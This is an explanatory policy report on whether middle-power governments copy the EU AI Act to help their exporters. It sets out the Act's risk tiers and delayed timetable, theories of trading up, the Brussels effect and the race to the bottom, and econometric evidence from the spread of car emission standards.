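# Do middle powers adopt AI safety rules to win market access?

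## The question, the countries and the European rules they might match

Since the European Union passed the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, governments from Chile to South Korea have begun to write their own. Many of these countries depend heavily on exports but build none of the most capable AI models, which come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Much of what they sell now includes AI, such as the driver-assistance system in a car, the program that reads scans in a medical device, or the software that sorts job applications. Governments whose firms export such products have to decide how strict their own AI laws should be.

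One expectation is that a middle power will tighten its AI rules to match those of the large market its firms sell to. Its exporters have to meet the foreign rules anyway, so a similar law at home costs them little and may make exporting easier. The opposite expectation is that it will loosen its rules, or hold back from tightening them, because AI developers and data-centre investors can choose between countries and a strict law might put them off. Access to foreign markets may also have little to do with the decision. Governments may copy a foreign law because it is the most complete model available, write one to build up an industry, or give way to pressure from Washington.

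The Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano reports in *Risk without borders* that EU policymakers meant their AI Act to be a blueprint for other countries. They expected the size of the EU's market and its head start to persuade others to follow, a mechanism known as the Brussels effect. The Council, which represents the member states, said the Act could set "a global standard for AI regulation".

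### Which countries are middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a state's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) rejected that usage in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* because they found wealth a poor guide to which governments matter for AI law. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

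Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at the edge of current capability. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate these models at the point of creation, but it has some influence over how companies deploy them, through its market, its regional influence or its own rule-making. To decide who hosts a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which is 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) of training compute. A jurisdiction counts as a middle power if, on published outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both build general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the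 threshold.

For a question about market access, the definition of a middle power must also cover exports, because a foreign market can influence a country's rules only if the country's firms sell there or hope to. Schwab and colleagues had no reason to select countries on that basis. They checked the spread of their sample with a composite score, on which Kenya ranked lowest and France highest. The score combines six clusters of indicators, which include economic weight, defence and diplomatic agility but not dependence on exports.

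The sample of twenty jurisdictions also includes the EU and two of its members, France and Germany. They qualify under the compute test because no European company has crossed the threshold. But the EU is the large market whose rules other governments may want to match, so it can't also be one of the governments deciding whether to match them. France and Germany don't face that decision either, because the AI Act binds them directly. Of the countries outside the EU that do face it, the sample includes South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Brazil, but not Vietnam, another exporter with a new AI law.

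### What counts as an AI safety rule

People use the phrase "AI safety rules" for laws that have little in common, and a country can be strict in one sense and lax in another.

Some rules impose duties on an AI system based on its use. A program that ranks job applicants carries obligations that a spam filter using the same technique does not. Other rules apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The argument for regulating developers is that training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the material can appear wherever the model is available.

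Other statutes mainly promote the industry. They set up funds, computing centres, training programmes and committees, and may add a few obligations. Schwab and colleagues note that much AI policy in the twenty jurisdictions they studied aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits through access to compute, skills, local-language capability and industrial strategy. They add that many governments find this the more pressing half of the question.

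Market access gives a government a reason to copy some of these rules but hardly any reason to copy others. Exporters of cars, devices and software sell AI systems, so they are affected by duties based on how a system is used. If a country without a frontier developer adopts duties for frontier models, something other than export interests probably explains it, because the country has no such developer whose market access it could protect. A promotional statute doesn't tighten any rules, so counting it would overstate how many countries "followed" the EU.

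### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act combines two of these approaches. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025), describes it as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal ranked uses of AI by risk, and the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models before the final text appeared in July 2024.

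The Act bans the uses at the top of the ranking. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this ban.

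High-risk systems are the tier below the banned ones, and a company may sell them once they meet a list of requirements. The provider has to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and protect the system against attack. Before sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that it meets the requirements. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring or biometric identification. It is also high-risk if it works as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment.

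The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in medical devices, which are listed in Section A of Annex I. Motor vehicles are in Section B. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI that the Act mostly does not apply directly to Section B products, and that corresponding requirements will later be added to each sector's own laws. The Act's full title, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the EU's vehicle-approval regulation among the laws it amends. Makers of diagnostic devices and sellers of recruitment software must therefore comply with the AI Act itself, while car makers will meet Europe's AI requirements through the vehicle approval they already have to obtain. Copying the Act's high-risk chapter would do little to help a country's car industry.

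Lighter transparency duties apply more widely. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, label deepfakes, and disclose their use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

General-purpose models have their own chapter in the law. Every provider must give information to the companies that build on its model and disclose something about its training data. Heavier duties on risk management, cybersecurity and incident reporting apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of equivalent impact. Under the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model there by its own decision and move the threshold as technology changes.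 The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, so a company from a middle power can fall into Europe's top tier without making its home country a host of frontier developers.

The summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives maximum fines of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches and for providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading information. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

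Article 2 of the EU AI Act, in the copy held by the research group ETO, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A firm in Bangalore that uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Munich therefore comes under the Act, even if it ships no product to Europe.

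This reach complicates the market-access argument. An exporter has to obey the Act on its European business whether or not its own government passes anything similar, and a strict law at home does not by itself open the European market. An executive at a Korean AI company said in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) that compliance costs would inevitably grow for Korean firms preparing to sell abroad, though he thought the rules might also make the country's AI industry more trustworthy and competitive. Anyone who believes that exports push governments towards the Act has to explain what a matching home law would add for firms like his.

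### Where the timetable stands in December 2026

The EU has been phasing in the AI Act since 2024, but the high-risk rules, which most concern exporters, have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. Less than a month before the first date, the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards, the absence of several national authorities, and the higher compliance costs that keeping to the original date would have caused. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

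| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that apply so far, including those on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; older generative systems must mark their output as synthetic |
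| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

Foreign legislators can copy the Act's general requirements, but most of the detail engineers need to meet them does not exist yet. That detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU has recognised. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for a set covering high-risk systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation.

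The Omnibus also took machinery, which includes industrial robots, out of the AI Act's direct scope and into sector law, as with cars. It narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding AI meant only for convenience or better performance unless its failure would endanger someone. It told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that companies need not meet the same requirement twice. Exporters also benefit from the grace period for older systems. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the rules start may keep selling that type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change. This gives exporters a fairly strong reason to start selling in the EU before December 2027.

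Observers disagree about how much these changes matter. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought time. 이 and 남 report that the Korean law firm Hwawoo similarly advised exporters that the requirements are unchanged despite the new deadline. Real Instituto Elcano, writing before the Omnibus passed, worried instead that it signalled a narrowing of scope that would damage the Act's standing as a model. It also complained that the Act did not ban sexual deepfakes or AI-generated child abuse material, a ban the Omnibus has since added.

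Raposo and Hwawoo seem more accurate about the substance of the rules. The list of requirements for high-risk systems has barely changed, so a country that copied it in 2024 would have little to rewrite. But no exporter has yet had to put a product through the EU's high-risk procedure, so governments that have already passed comparable duties did so in anticipation of European rules or for reasons of their own. South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026, nearly two years before the first European high-risk deadline.

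## How access to a large market could raise or lower a country's rules

In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) gave the best-known explanation of why an exporter would want its own country to copy strict foreign rules. He argued that trade sometimes strengthens environmental and consumer protection, because exporters can gain from a strict law at home. He was responding to critics of free trade, who had warned that open markets would weaken such protection.

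### Trading up

The argument begins with a large, rich market that sets a strict standard for a product and turns away goods that fail it. Foreign firms that want to keep selling there redesign their products. Because one long production run costs less per unit than two shorter ones, they start selling the strict version at home as well. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that a strict home law then becomes attractive to these firms. It adds little to their costs, but local rivals who have never sold abroad have to pay for changes that the exporters have already made.

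Vogel called this the California effect because other American states followed California when it tightened its car emission standards. The lobbying can unite environmental groups, which want the law for its own sake, with exporters, which want it because it burdens their competitors. Vogel and Kagan call such partners "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal sellers who both gained from bans on alcohol.

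*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) collects several cases that fit the idea that exporting to a stricter market can raise a country's own rules. In the 1980s Germany pressed the European Commission for stricter car emission standards. German firms were already building cars for the stricter American market, and tighter European limits put some of their European rivals at a disadvantage. India banned the production and import of certain chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer of its leather goods, had legislated against them. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) describes an earlier dispute in which trade also explains who resisted. Germany and Britain, Europe's large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal.

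A handful of cases can't show how common the pattern is, as Perkins and Neumayer themselves point out. They and Saikawa later tested it statistically on car emission standards, and the results support it.

Vogel and Kagan conclude that trade with a stricter country is most likely to lead an exporter to tighten its own rules when the stricter market is large compared with the exporter's own, when the gap between the two sets of rules is wide, and when changing the law costs little compared with the value of the sales. The United States kept its rules even though it lost an important market when the European Community banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, because changing them would have been expensive. Canada tightened its car emission standards to keep up with the United States, its main customer. Hoberg and colleagues, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, remark that the pressure on Canada would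 be quite different if 80 percent of its exports went to Mexico.

### Why the argument fits products better than production methods

Trading up works only if the importing country can refuse goods that break its rules. It can do this for product standards, such as limits on car exhaust, because inspectors can test the goods, but seldom for process standards, because the finished goods look the same however they were made. Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, gives the example of steel, which is the same whether or not the furnace had expensive emission controls. A steelmaker can therefore sell abroad without following foreign pollution rules, and has no reason to lobby for them at home.

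Competition may even lower process standards. Holzinger and Knill (2004), in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, reason that a government that requires filters on its own steelworks raises their costs but not their foreign competitors' costs, so it is tempted to relax the requirement. The EU's history supports this distinction between product and process standards. Golub, in a study that Vogel and Kagan summarise, found that member states harmonised many product standards close to the level of the strictest members, but their common process standards often settled near what most members already required.

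AI rules don't fall neatly on one side of this line. The EU AI Act's duties on training data and risk management govern how a company builds a system, but the EU enforces them as conditions of sale, so a foreign provider can't escape them by doing the work elsewhere. The European Community did something similar when it tied fur imports to a ban on leg-hold traps, a rule about how trappers work. Vogel and Kagan report that this led to stricter policies in Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States. Trading up could therefore spread much of the Act's high-risk chapter. It is much less likely to spread rules that no one can attach to a product, such as limits on the electricity a data centre uses.

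### When one version is cheaper than two

The argument also holds only if selling one version everywhere saves money, which depends on a firm's costs and sales. Suppose a firm in a middle power sells a device both in the EU and at home. Meeting the European rule adds 5 euros to the cost of each unit. The firm could keep a second, cheaper version for home buyers, but the separate design, testing and stock would cost 150,000 euros a year. European units cost the same either way, so the choice depends only on how many units the firm sells at home.

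| Home sales a year | Extra cost of selling the strict version at home | Cost of keeping a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | €100,000 | €150,000 | One version |
| 30,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 | No difference |
| 200,000 | €1,000,000 | €150,000 | Two versions |

If the firm sells 20,000 units at home, it sells the strict version there even though no law requires it. This costs it 100,000 euros a year that its local rivals don't spend. A matching home law would cost it nothing more and would remove the rivals' advantage of 5 euros a unit. The firm therefore has good reason to ask its government to copy the European rule, preferably in the same words so that one set of test reports serves both markets.

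If the firm sells 200,000 units at home, it keeps selling the cheap version there. A matching law would end that and raise its yearly cost from 150,000 euros to a million, so it will probably oppose the law or ask for a weaker one. It would lose less if it could charge buyers at home more, which is easier when the law binds every seller. If all sellers raised prices by the full 5 euros and no buyer dropped out, the firm would gain 150,000 euros, because it would no longer pay for a second version. Its position therefore depends on how buyers at home respond to higher prices as well as on how many there are.

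Either firm might also want something narrower than a law, such as a laboratory in its own country whose certificates the EU accepts. That would make exporting cheaper without changing what anyone sells at home, so exporters who lobby only for this are not asking for stricter domestic rules.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue that before a company chooses between one version and two, it decides whether to stay in the European market at all. Its European sales must earn enough to cover the cost of the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung also separate costs that rise with each unit from one-off costs. Writing a risk-management procedure is mostly a one-off cost, so extending it to other countries is cheap. A rule of that kind therefore favours a single version, even for a firm with large home sales. The cost of selling AI in two versions varies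 by product.

### Pressure from competitors and foreign investors

In Vogel's account, the pressure comes from a country's customers. Saikawa calls this direct export pressure and adds an indirect kind from countries that compete for the same customers. When rival exporters face a strict standard at home, their cars may look more advanced to foreign buyers. Firms elsewhere install the same technology to keep up, then lobby for a national standard so that cheaper local producers can't undercut them. Saikawa expects stronger pressure on firms that depend on a few export markets.

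Saikawa's main example is China, which adopted European emission standards in 2000. Until the early 1990s, Chinese carmakers sold almost entirely at home, and their few exports went mainly to developing countries without standards. Pressure on them grew from the mid-1990s as more countries adopted standards. Managers, researchers, officials and others she interviewed in China said that firms with the technology lobbied for the European rules. Other domestic firms strongly opposed them. But the government also wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, so the case can't show that exports alone would have been enough.

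Foreign investors can have a similar influence. Perkins and Neumayer explain that multinational companies often bring the technology they developed for strict countries to their factories elsewhere, because redesigning it is expensive and campaigners may criticise them for using worse technology. They then compete with local firms that meet only the local rules, which gives them a reason to lobby for stricter ones. Scholars call this investing up. It depends on what investors already do rather than on border checks, so it can apply to process standards too.

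For AI, the effect depends on which rules the investors already follow. The leading developers' home governments don't impose the EU AI Act, so these companies would have reason to favour similar rules in a middle power only if they applied their European practices worldwide and faced local competitors. They may face few in a country without a frontier developer.

### The Brussels effect and the size of the market

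The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended Vogel's idea to the EU as a whole in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version, sets out five conditions under which a single jurisdiction's rules can become global.

1. The jurisdiction has market power, meaning a market that foreign firms can't easily replace. Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted to European rules on recycling old vehicles, while American makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, hardly did.
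2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write detailed rules and the authority to punish firms that break them.
3. It prefers strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others as well.
4. It regulates inelastic targets, meaning things that can't move away to escape the rule. European consumers stay in Europe, while capital can leave.
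5. The firm's conduct or production is non-divisible, meaning that different standards for different markets are illegal, technically impossible or too expensive. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, for example, the companies couldn't merge in America alone.

The de facto effect occurs when all five conditions hold and companies apply the EU's rules elsewhere without any foreign government requiring it. The de jure effect follows if exporters that already comply persuade their own governments to write the rules into law. In the example, the firm with 20,000 home sales produces a de facto effect by itself, and the de jure effect depends on whether its lobbying succeeds. Both differ from the Act's direct reach over foreign providers. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people often use "Brussels effect" loosely for all of these and for the EU's influence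 on international agreements.

The evidence is weakest for the step from company practice to foreign law. Bradford writes that governments often don't formally adopt the stricter rules, and that businesses may follow EU rules while other governments keep their own. Siegmann and Anderljung found that the lobbying route was common for American and Californian rules, but they knew of only one demonstrated case for EU rules, a voluntary environmental management scheme. Companies could therefore adopt European AI practices widely without any middle power changing its law.

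Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that the AI Act meets Bradford's conditions as well as earlier EU laws did. The Act may not be the strictest rule on every point, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. Other governments may lack the expertise to apply its chapter on high-risk systems. Companies that can sell a separate European version, or that find the rules too burdensome, may lobby other governments not to copy them. The late technical standards are also evidence against the EU's regulatory capacity.

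In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner attributes the power to set rules mainly to market size. He argues that the governments of the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, write the rules that others follow. If those governments agree, other countries converge on their standard, and if they disagree, each promotes its own and smaller countries divide between them. In his view, smaller states can slow negotiations down but can't affect the outcome. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, accept that size matters but argue that a government also needs capable regulators to turn it into influence, a point Bradford adopted.

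Drezner and Bradford disagree about genetically modified food. Drezner describes a stalemate in which the United States and the EU kept opposite rules and other countries split between them. Bradford points to American farmers who grew only crops that the EU had approved, because keeping two harvests apart was too expensive. Both can be right, because Drezner describes governments' laws and Bradford describes how businesses behave. Drezner's account gives the clearer prediction about middle powers' laws. Where Washington and Brussels disagree about AI, countries that sell mainly to Europe should lean towards European rules, and countries that depend more on the United States should not.

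### How competition could lower the rules

Open markets could also lower a country's rules through a race to the bottom, a theory that Drezner describes but rejects as a general account. In this theory, owners of capital look for the highest return, and strict rules reduce it by raising production costs. Firms move to countries with laxer rules, or buy from them. Governments that fear losing investment and tax revenue relax their own rules, other governments respond by relaxing theirs, and standards end up at the lowest common level.

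The model comes from American company law. A firm can register in any state and do business in all of them, so states that wanted the registration fees competed to offer rules that managers liked, and Delaware won. Registration is especially well suited to such a race because a firm can change it without moving a factory or losing a customer.

Most businesses are harder to move, and the argument that competition for them lowers a country's rules depends on several assumptions. Complying must cost enough to affect where firms locate, and moving must be cheap. Spar and Yoffie, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, expect the greatest downward pressure where products are much the same everywhere, countries' rules differ a lot, and firms have little money tied up in buildings and contracts. A firm that moves must also be able to sell back into the country it left, but Holzinger and Knill note that governments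 can often block such imports on health or environmental grounds.

Governments may not cut their rules too far even when firms can move. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab modelled places that compete for mobile capital to raise local wages. They showed that if the workers in each place are alike and vote by majority, each place chooses the socially best environmental standard. *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation* later found that this result is unlikely to hold if permission to pollute itself makes mobile firms more productive.

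Regulatory chill occurs when a government leaves its existing rules alone but drops or postpones new ones because it fears losing business. This can happen without a full race to the bottom, even if no company moves and the fear is mistaken. Professor Engel surveyed American state environmental regulators and concluded that many states relax their standards to attract industry, although the standards have little effect on where firms locate. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, caution against dismissing firms' complaints entirely, since even small costs probably have some effect. Chill is also hard to detect because, as Vogel and Kagan observe, protection can improve for years while governments hold back from the higher level that voters want.

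AI companies make a version of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports, and criticizes, OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with little oversight. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly predicts that, within the EU, some developers may choose whichever national testing scheme seems most lenient.

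The assumptions fit some AI investments better than others. A company deciding where to build a data centre can play governments off against one another, but it loses much of that leverage once it has built. A rule about AI systems sold in a country binds domestic and foreign sellers alike, so moving its offices would not exempt a company, which would have to stop selling there. Few companies would give up the EU market, but a developer could withhold a product from Chile or Kenya and lose little. In a middle power, the more credible threat may therefore be to withdraw a product. A government that also hopes for data centres might give way on its AI law even if data-centre investors care little about it.

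### Other reasons a country might copy a rule

Rules also spread for reasons that have little to do with exporters or investors. Saikawa tests her explanation against three alternatives: foreign pressure, learning and imitation.

Foreign coercion can raise or lower a country's rules. Drezner describes how the United States used bilateral trade agreements to obtain stronger patent protection for medicines than world trade rules required. A powerful government could also demand that a partner drop an AI rule. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was unlikely to force its AI rules on other countries, because the draft AI Act had no clause rewarding countries for equivalent laws.

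Learning means that a government adopts a rule after seeing it work elsewhere. Governments cannot yet learn this way from the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems, which have not started to apply. A government can imitate a foreign law before anyone knows how it works in practice, because the text seems well made, it comes from a respected source, or drafting a new law would take too long. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developing economies will choose between foreign models of digital regulation mainly by what they cost to adopt.

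Siegmann and Anderljung expected imitation of the EU to be most likely in jurisdictions that are smaller than the United States and China, value compatibility with EU rules, and have no large AI companies to oppose them. This is close to a description of a middle power. It also combines market access with imitation, so the two are hard to separate. They also note that governments may pass similar laws simply because they face the same problem.

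### What evidence each explanation would leave

Any of these routes can produce a law that resembles the EU's, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of which route a country took. How the law came about and what it contains are better evidence.

- Who lobbied. If trading up is at work, exporters should support a binding law, especially those with small home sales, and firms that sell only at home should resist it. Investing up would bring in foreign-owned companies on the same side. Under a race to the bottom or regulatory chill, developers and investors warn that they will leave or stay away, or ministers cite that danger themselves. Coercion should leave demands from a foreign government, often in trade talks. In cases of learning or imitation, officials and academics lead, and business is divided or absent.
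- Timing. Exporters have most reason to act once the foreign rule is settled and they have begun to comply. A law that follows soon after a competitor's suggests indirect export pressure. Learning has to wait for results, imitation doesn't, and a concession under coercion should come close to a negotiation or a threat.
- Which clauses the law copies. Exporters need the duties that apply to what they sell, with matching definitions and test procedures. A country that imitates may also copy chapters that none of its firms need, such as duties on frontier models.
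- Legal force. Guidance doesn't bind an exporter's local rivals, so trading up requires hard law with penalties. A government worried about investment is more likely to choose soft law, low fines or a long grace period.
- Whether cuts follow rivals' cuts. In a race to the bottom, a government loosens its rules after a competitor for the same investment has done so, and is slower to follow a competitor that tightens. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, found such a lopsided pattern over 35 years in how American states enforced federal mining and air pollution law. Regulatory chill leaves fainter signs, mainly clauses that disappear between a draft and the final law. Occasionally a government writes its restraint down. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, traced the spread of American state laws that forbid regulators to go further than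 federal pollution rules, and found that economic competition between states helped to drive it.

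## What car emission standards show

Limits on car exhaust are the best-measured case of trading up. Dozens of countries have adopted them, mostly by copying a larger market, and trade statistics record the value of each country's car exports to every other country. Researchers can therefore check whether countries that export cars to strict markets adopt strict limits themselves.

In 1970 the United States passed a law to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90 percent, though it postponed full compliance until 1983. Japan enforced comparable limits from 1978, and the EU followed with its Euro 1 standard in 1992. Carmakers needed a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that breaks down the pollutants, to meet any of these standards. The EU has since tightened its limits in numbered steps, from 2.72 grams of carbon monoxide per kilometre under Euro 1 to 1 gram under Euro 4.

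Saikawa counted two countries with car emission limits at this level in 1976, 46 in 2000 and 67 in 2009. Thirty-six of the 67 were developing countries, including Bangladesh and Nepal. Outside the EU, no international agreement obliged countries to adopt the limits, and no country had repealed them when she wrote.

### Selling to strict markets

Perkins and Neumayer graded the exhaust rules of up to 147 countries from 0 to 4. A country with no limits, or limits weaker than Euro 1, scored 0. A country that enforced Euro 1 scored 1, and so on up to 4 for Euro 4. For the few countries with American or Japanese rules, they used the nearest Euro equivalent. They left out the rich countries whose rules others were copying, including Japan and the whole EU, but their list of omitted countries doesn't include South Korea.

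They wanted to know whether countries that export more cars to strict markets have higher grades. To measure those exports, they multiplied the value of a country's car and parts exports to each destination by that destination's grade (5 for Euro 5 or its equivalent) and added up the results. This weighted total of other countries' grades is called a "spatial lag". In the invented example below, three countries sell to one market at grade 5 and another with no limits.

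| | Exports to the grade 5 market | Exports to the grade 0 market | Spatial lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $4 billion | $1 billion | 4 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 20 |
| Country B | $1 billion | $4 billion | 1 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 5 |
| Country C | $0.5 billion | none | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

Countries A and B export the same amount, but A scores four times as high because most of its sales go to the strict market. Country C sells only to the strict market but scores lowest, because the measure is based on the value of exports to that market, not their share of a country's total exports. Perkins and Neumayer reasoned that firms selling large volumes to strict markets have the most to gain from building a single car for all markets. A version of the measure that combined shares with each country's weight in world car exports gave similar results.

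The study also tested investing up, using the total stock of foreign investment in each country's car industry. No data set showed where that investment came from, so the measure counts investment from strict and lax countries alike.

The study's first test compared countries in 2008, using average exports and investment over the previous five years. It used an ordered logit, a method for ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between the ranks. Countries with a higher spatial lag had stricter rules. The estimated size of the effect comes from a version that covers 112 countries and controls for income and the number of cars on the road. In that version, a rise of one standard deviation in the spatial lag increased the odds of being one step higher by 90.2 percent, which would turn an even chance of reaching the next step into about a 66 percent chance. A rise of one standard deviation in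 foreign investment increased the odds by 44.7 percent, which would turn an even chance into about 59 percent.

These estimates depend on the control variables. With only income as a control, the export coefficient was 0.138. It fell to 0.054 when Perkins and Neumayer added the number of cars, which also meant dropping 35 countries with missing data. When they added each country's general openness to trade and investment, exports remained statistically significant but investment in the car industry did not.

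The second, more demanding test follows countries from 1993 to 2008 and uses country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself in other years, so lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of environmental law, can't produce the result. Year effects likewise rule out worldwide trends as the cause. Across four versions, with 1,923 to 2,281 observations from 130 to 151 countries, the export coefficient stayed between 0.0217 and 0.0226 and was significant at the 1 percent level. When a country's car exports to strict markets grew, or those markets became stricter, its own rules tended to be stricter the following year.

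Perkins and Neumayer don't say how large this second effect is, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 2008 results imply that one standard deviation of the spatial lag is about 12 units. If the measure varied as much over the longer period, a 12-unit rise would be associated with an increase of about a quarter of a Euro step (12 × 0.022), which is fairly small.

Foreign investment had no significant effect in the second test. The data had many gaps, which Perkins and Neumayer filled with zeros, so they warn against reading this result as evidence that investing up doesn't happen. That leaves the 2008 comparison as the only evidence for investing up, and it can't show whether foreign carmakers pushed for stricter rules or simply chose countries likely to have them.

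### The decision to adopt a first standard

Saikawa studied an earlier decision, whether a country adopted any limits at the level of Euro 1 or its American and Japanese equivalents. Her data cover 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, with one observation per country for each year until it adopts, or 2,096 in all. She used the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with limits, while the other study used the value of exports.

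The coefficient on that share was 1.790, significant at the 5 percent level. This means that a country that sent all its car exports to regulated markets had odds of adopting in a given year about six times as high as a similar country that sent none. Adoption occurred in only about 1 percent of Saikawa's observations, so the chance would rise from about 1 percent a year to nearly 6 percent. That comparison is extreme, since the average share was under 12 percent. A rise of one standard deviation, about 25 percentage points, would increase the odds by about 56 percent. For developing countries alone the coefficient was slightly larger, at 2.161, but Saikawa reports it as significant only at the 10 percent level.

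She also found support for indirect export pressure, which comes from rival exporters. Countries that sell to few markets and have a small share of each score low on her index for it, and low-scoring countries were more likely to adopt. The index is awkward, though, because countries that export almost no cars also score low, and their firms presumably feel little pressure from rivals abroad.

Exports were one of several influences on adoption. Countries were more likely to adopt standards when more of the world already had, which suggests imitation, and when they belonged to more environmental organisations, which she reads as a sign of learning. Richer countries also adopted sooner. Foreign aid, her stand-in for outside pressure, had no significant effect. Her model can't show which influence decided any one case.

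### Whether adopting the limits increased exports

If governments adopt foreign standards to help their exporters, exports should rise afterwards. Saikawa tested this on 47,322 observations of car exports between countries. She used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

She writes that exports are about 120 percent higher when both countries have standards than when only the exporter does. That calculation uses slightly different figures from the coefficients in her main table, which imply about 98 percent. Either way, the result is large and statistically significant.

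An exporting government would instead want to know what it gains by adopting limits that its customers already have. Based on the coefficients in the table, its exports to those customers would be 4.7 times as high, which is too large an increase to attribute to a law. More likely, many governments adopted the limits at about the time their carmakers became able to compete abroad.

The results for poorer countries also raise doubts about the market-access argument. If market access fully explained the higher exports, the gain should have depended on the customer's rules. Among developing countries alone, those with standards exported more cars, but the extra gain from selling to customers who also had standards was not significant. When Saikawa split the sample by income, the extra gain was significant for upper-middle-income countries and absent for lower-middle-income ones, whose exports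 were higher whatever their customers required. She suggests that adoption showed other developing countries that these exporters could build modern cars, but the pattern would look the same if their car industries were growing for other reasons.

### Strict cars abroad and cheaper cars at home

Neither study covers the first step in trading up, when exporters start selling the strict version of their product at home. European carmakers were slow to take this step. The engineering paper *Evolution of Motor Vehicle Emission Control Legislation in Europe* tries to explain why buyers in one country that exported cars to the United States waited about ten years longer than Americans for catalyst cars. Firms could evidently afford to make two versions. Part of the reason for the delay was that catalytic converters need unleaded petrol, which most European filling stations didn't sell.

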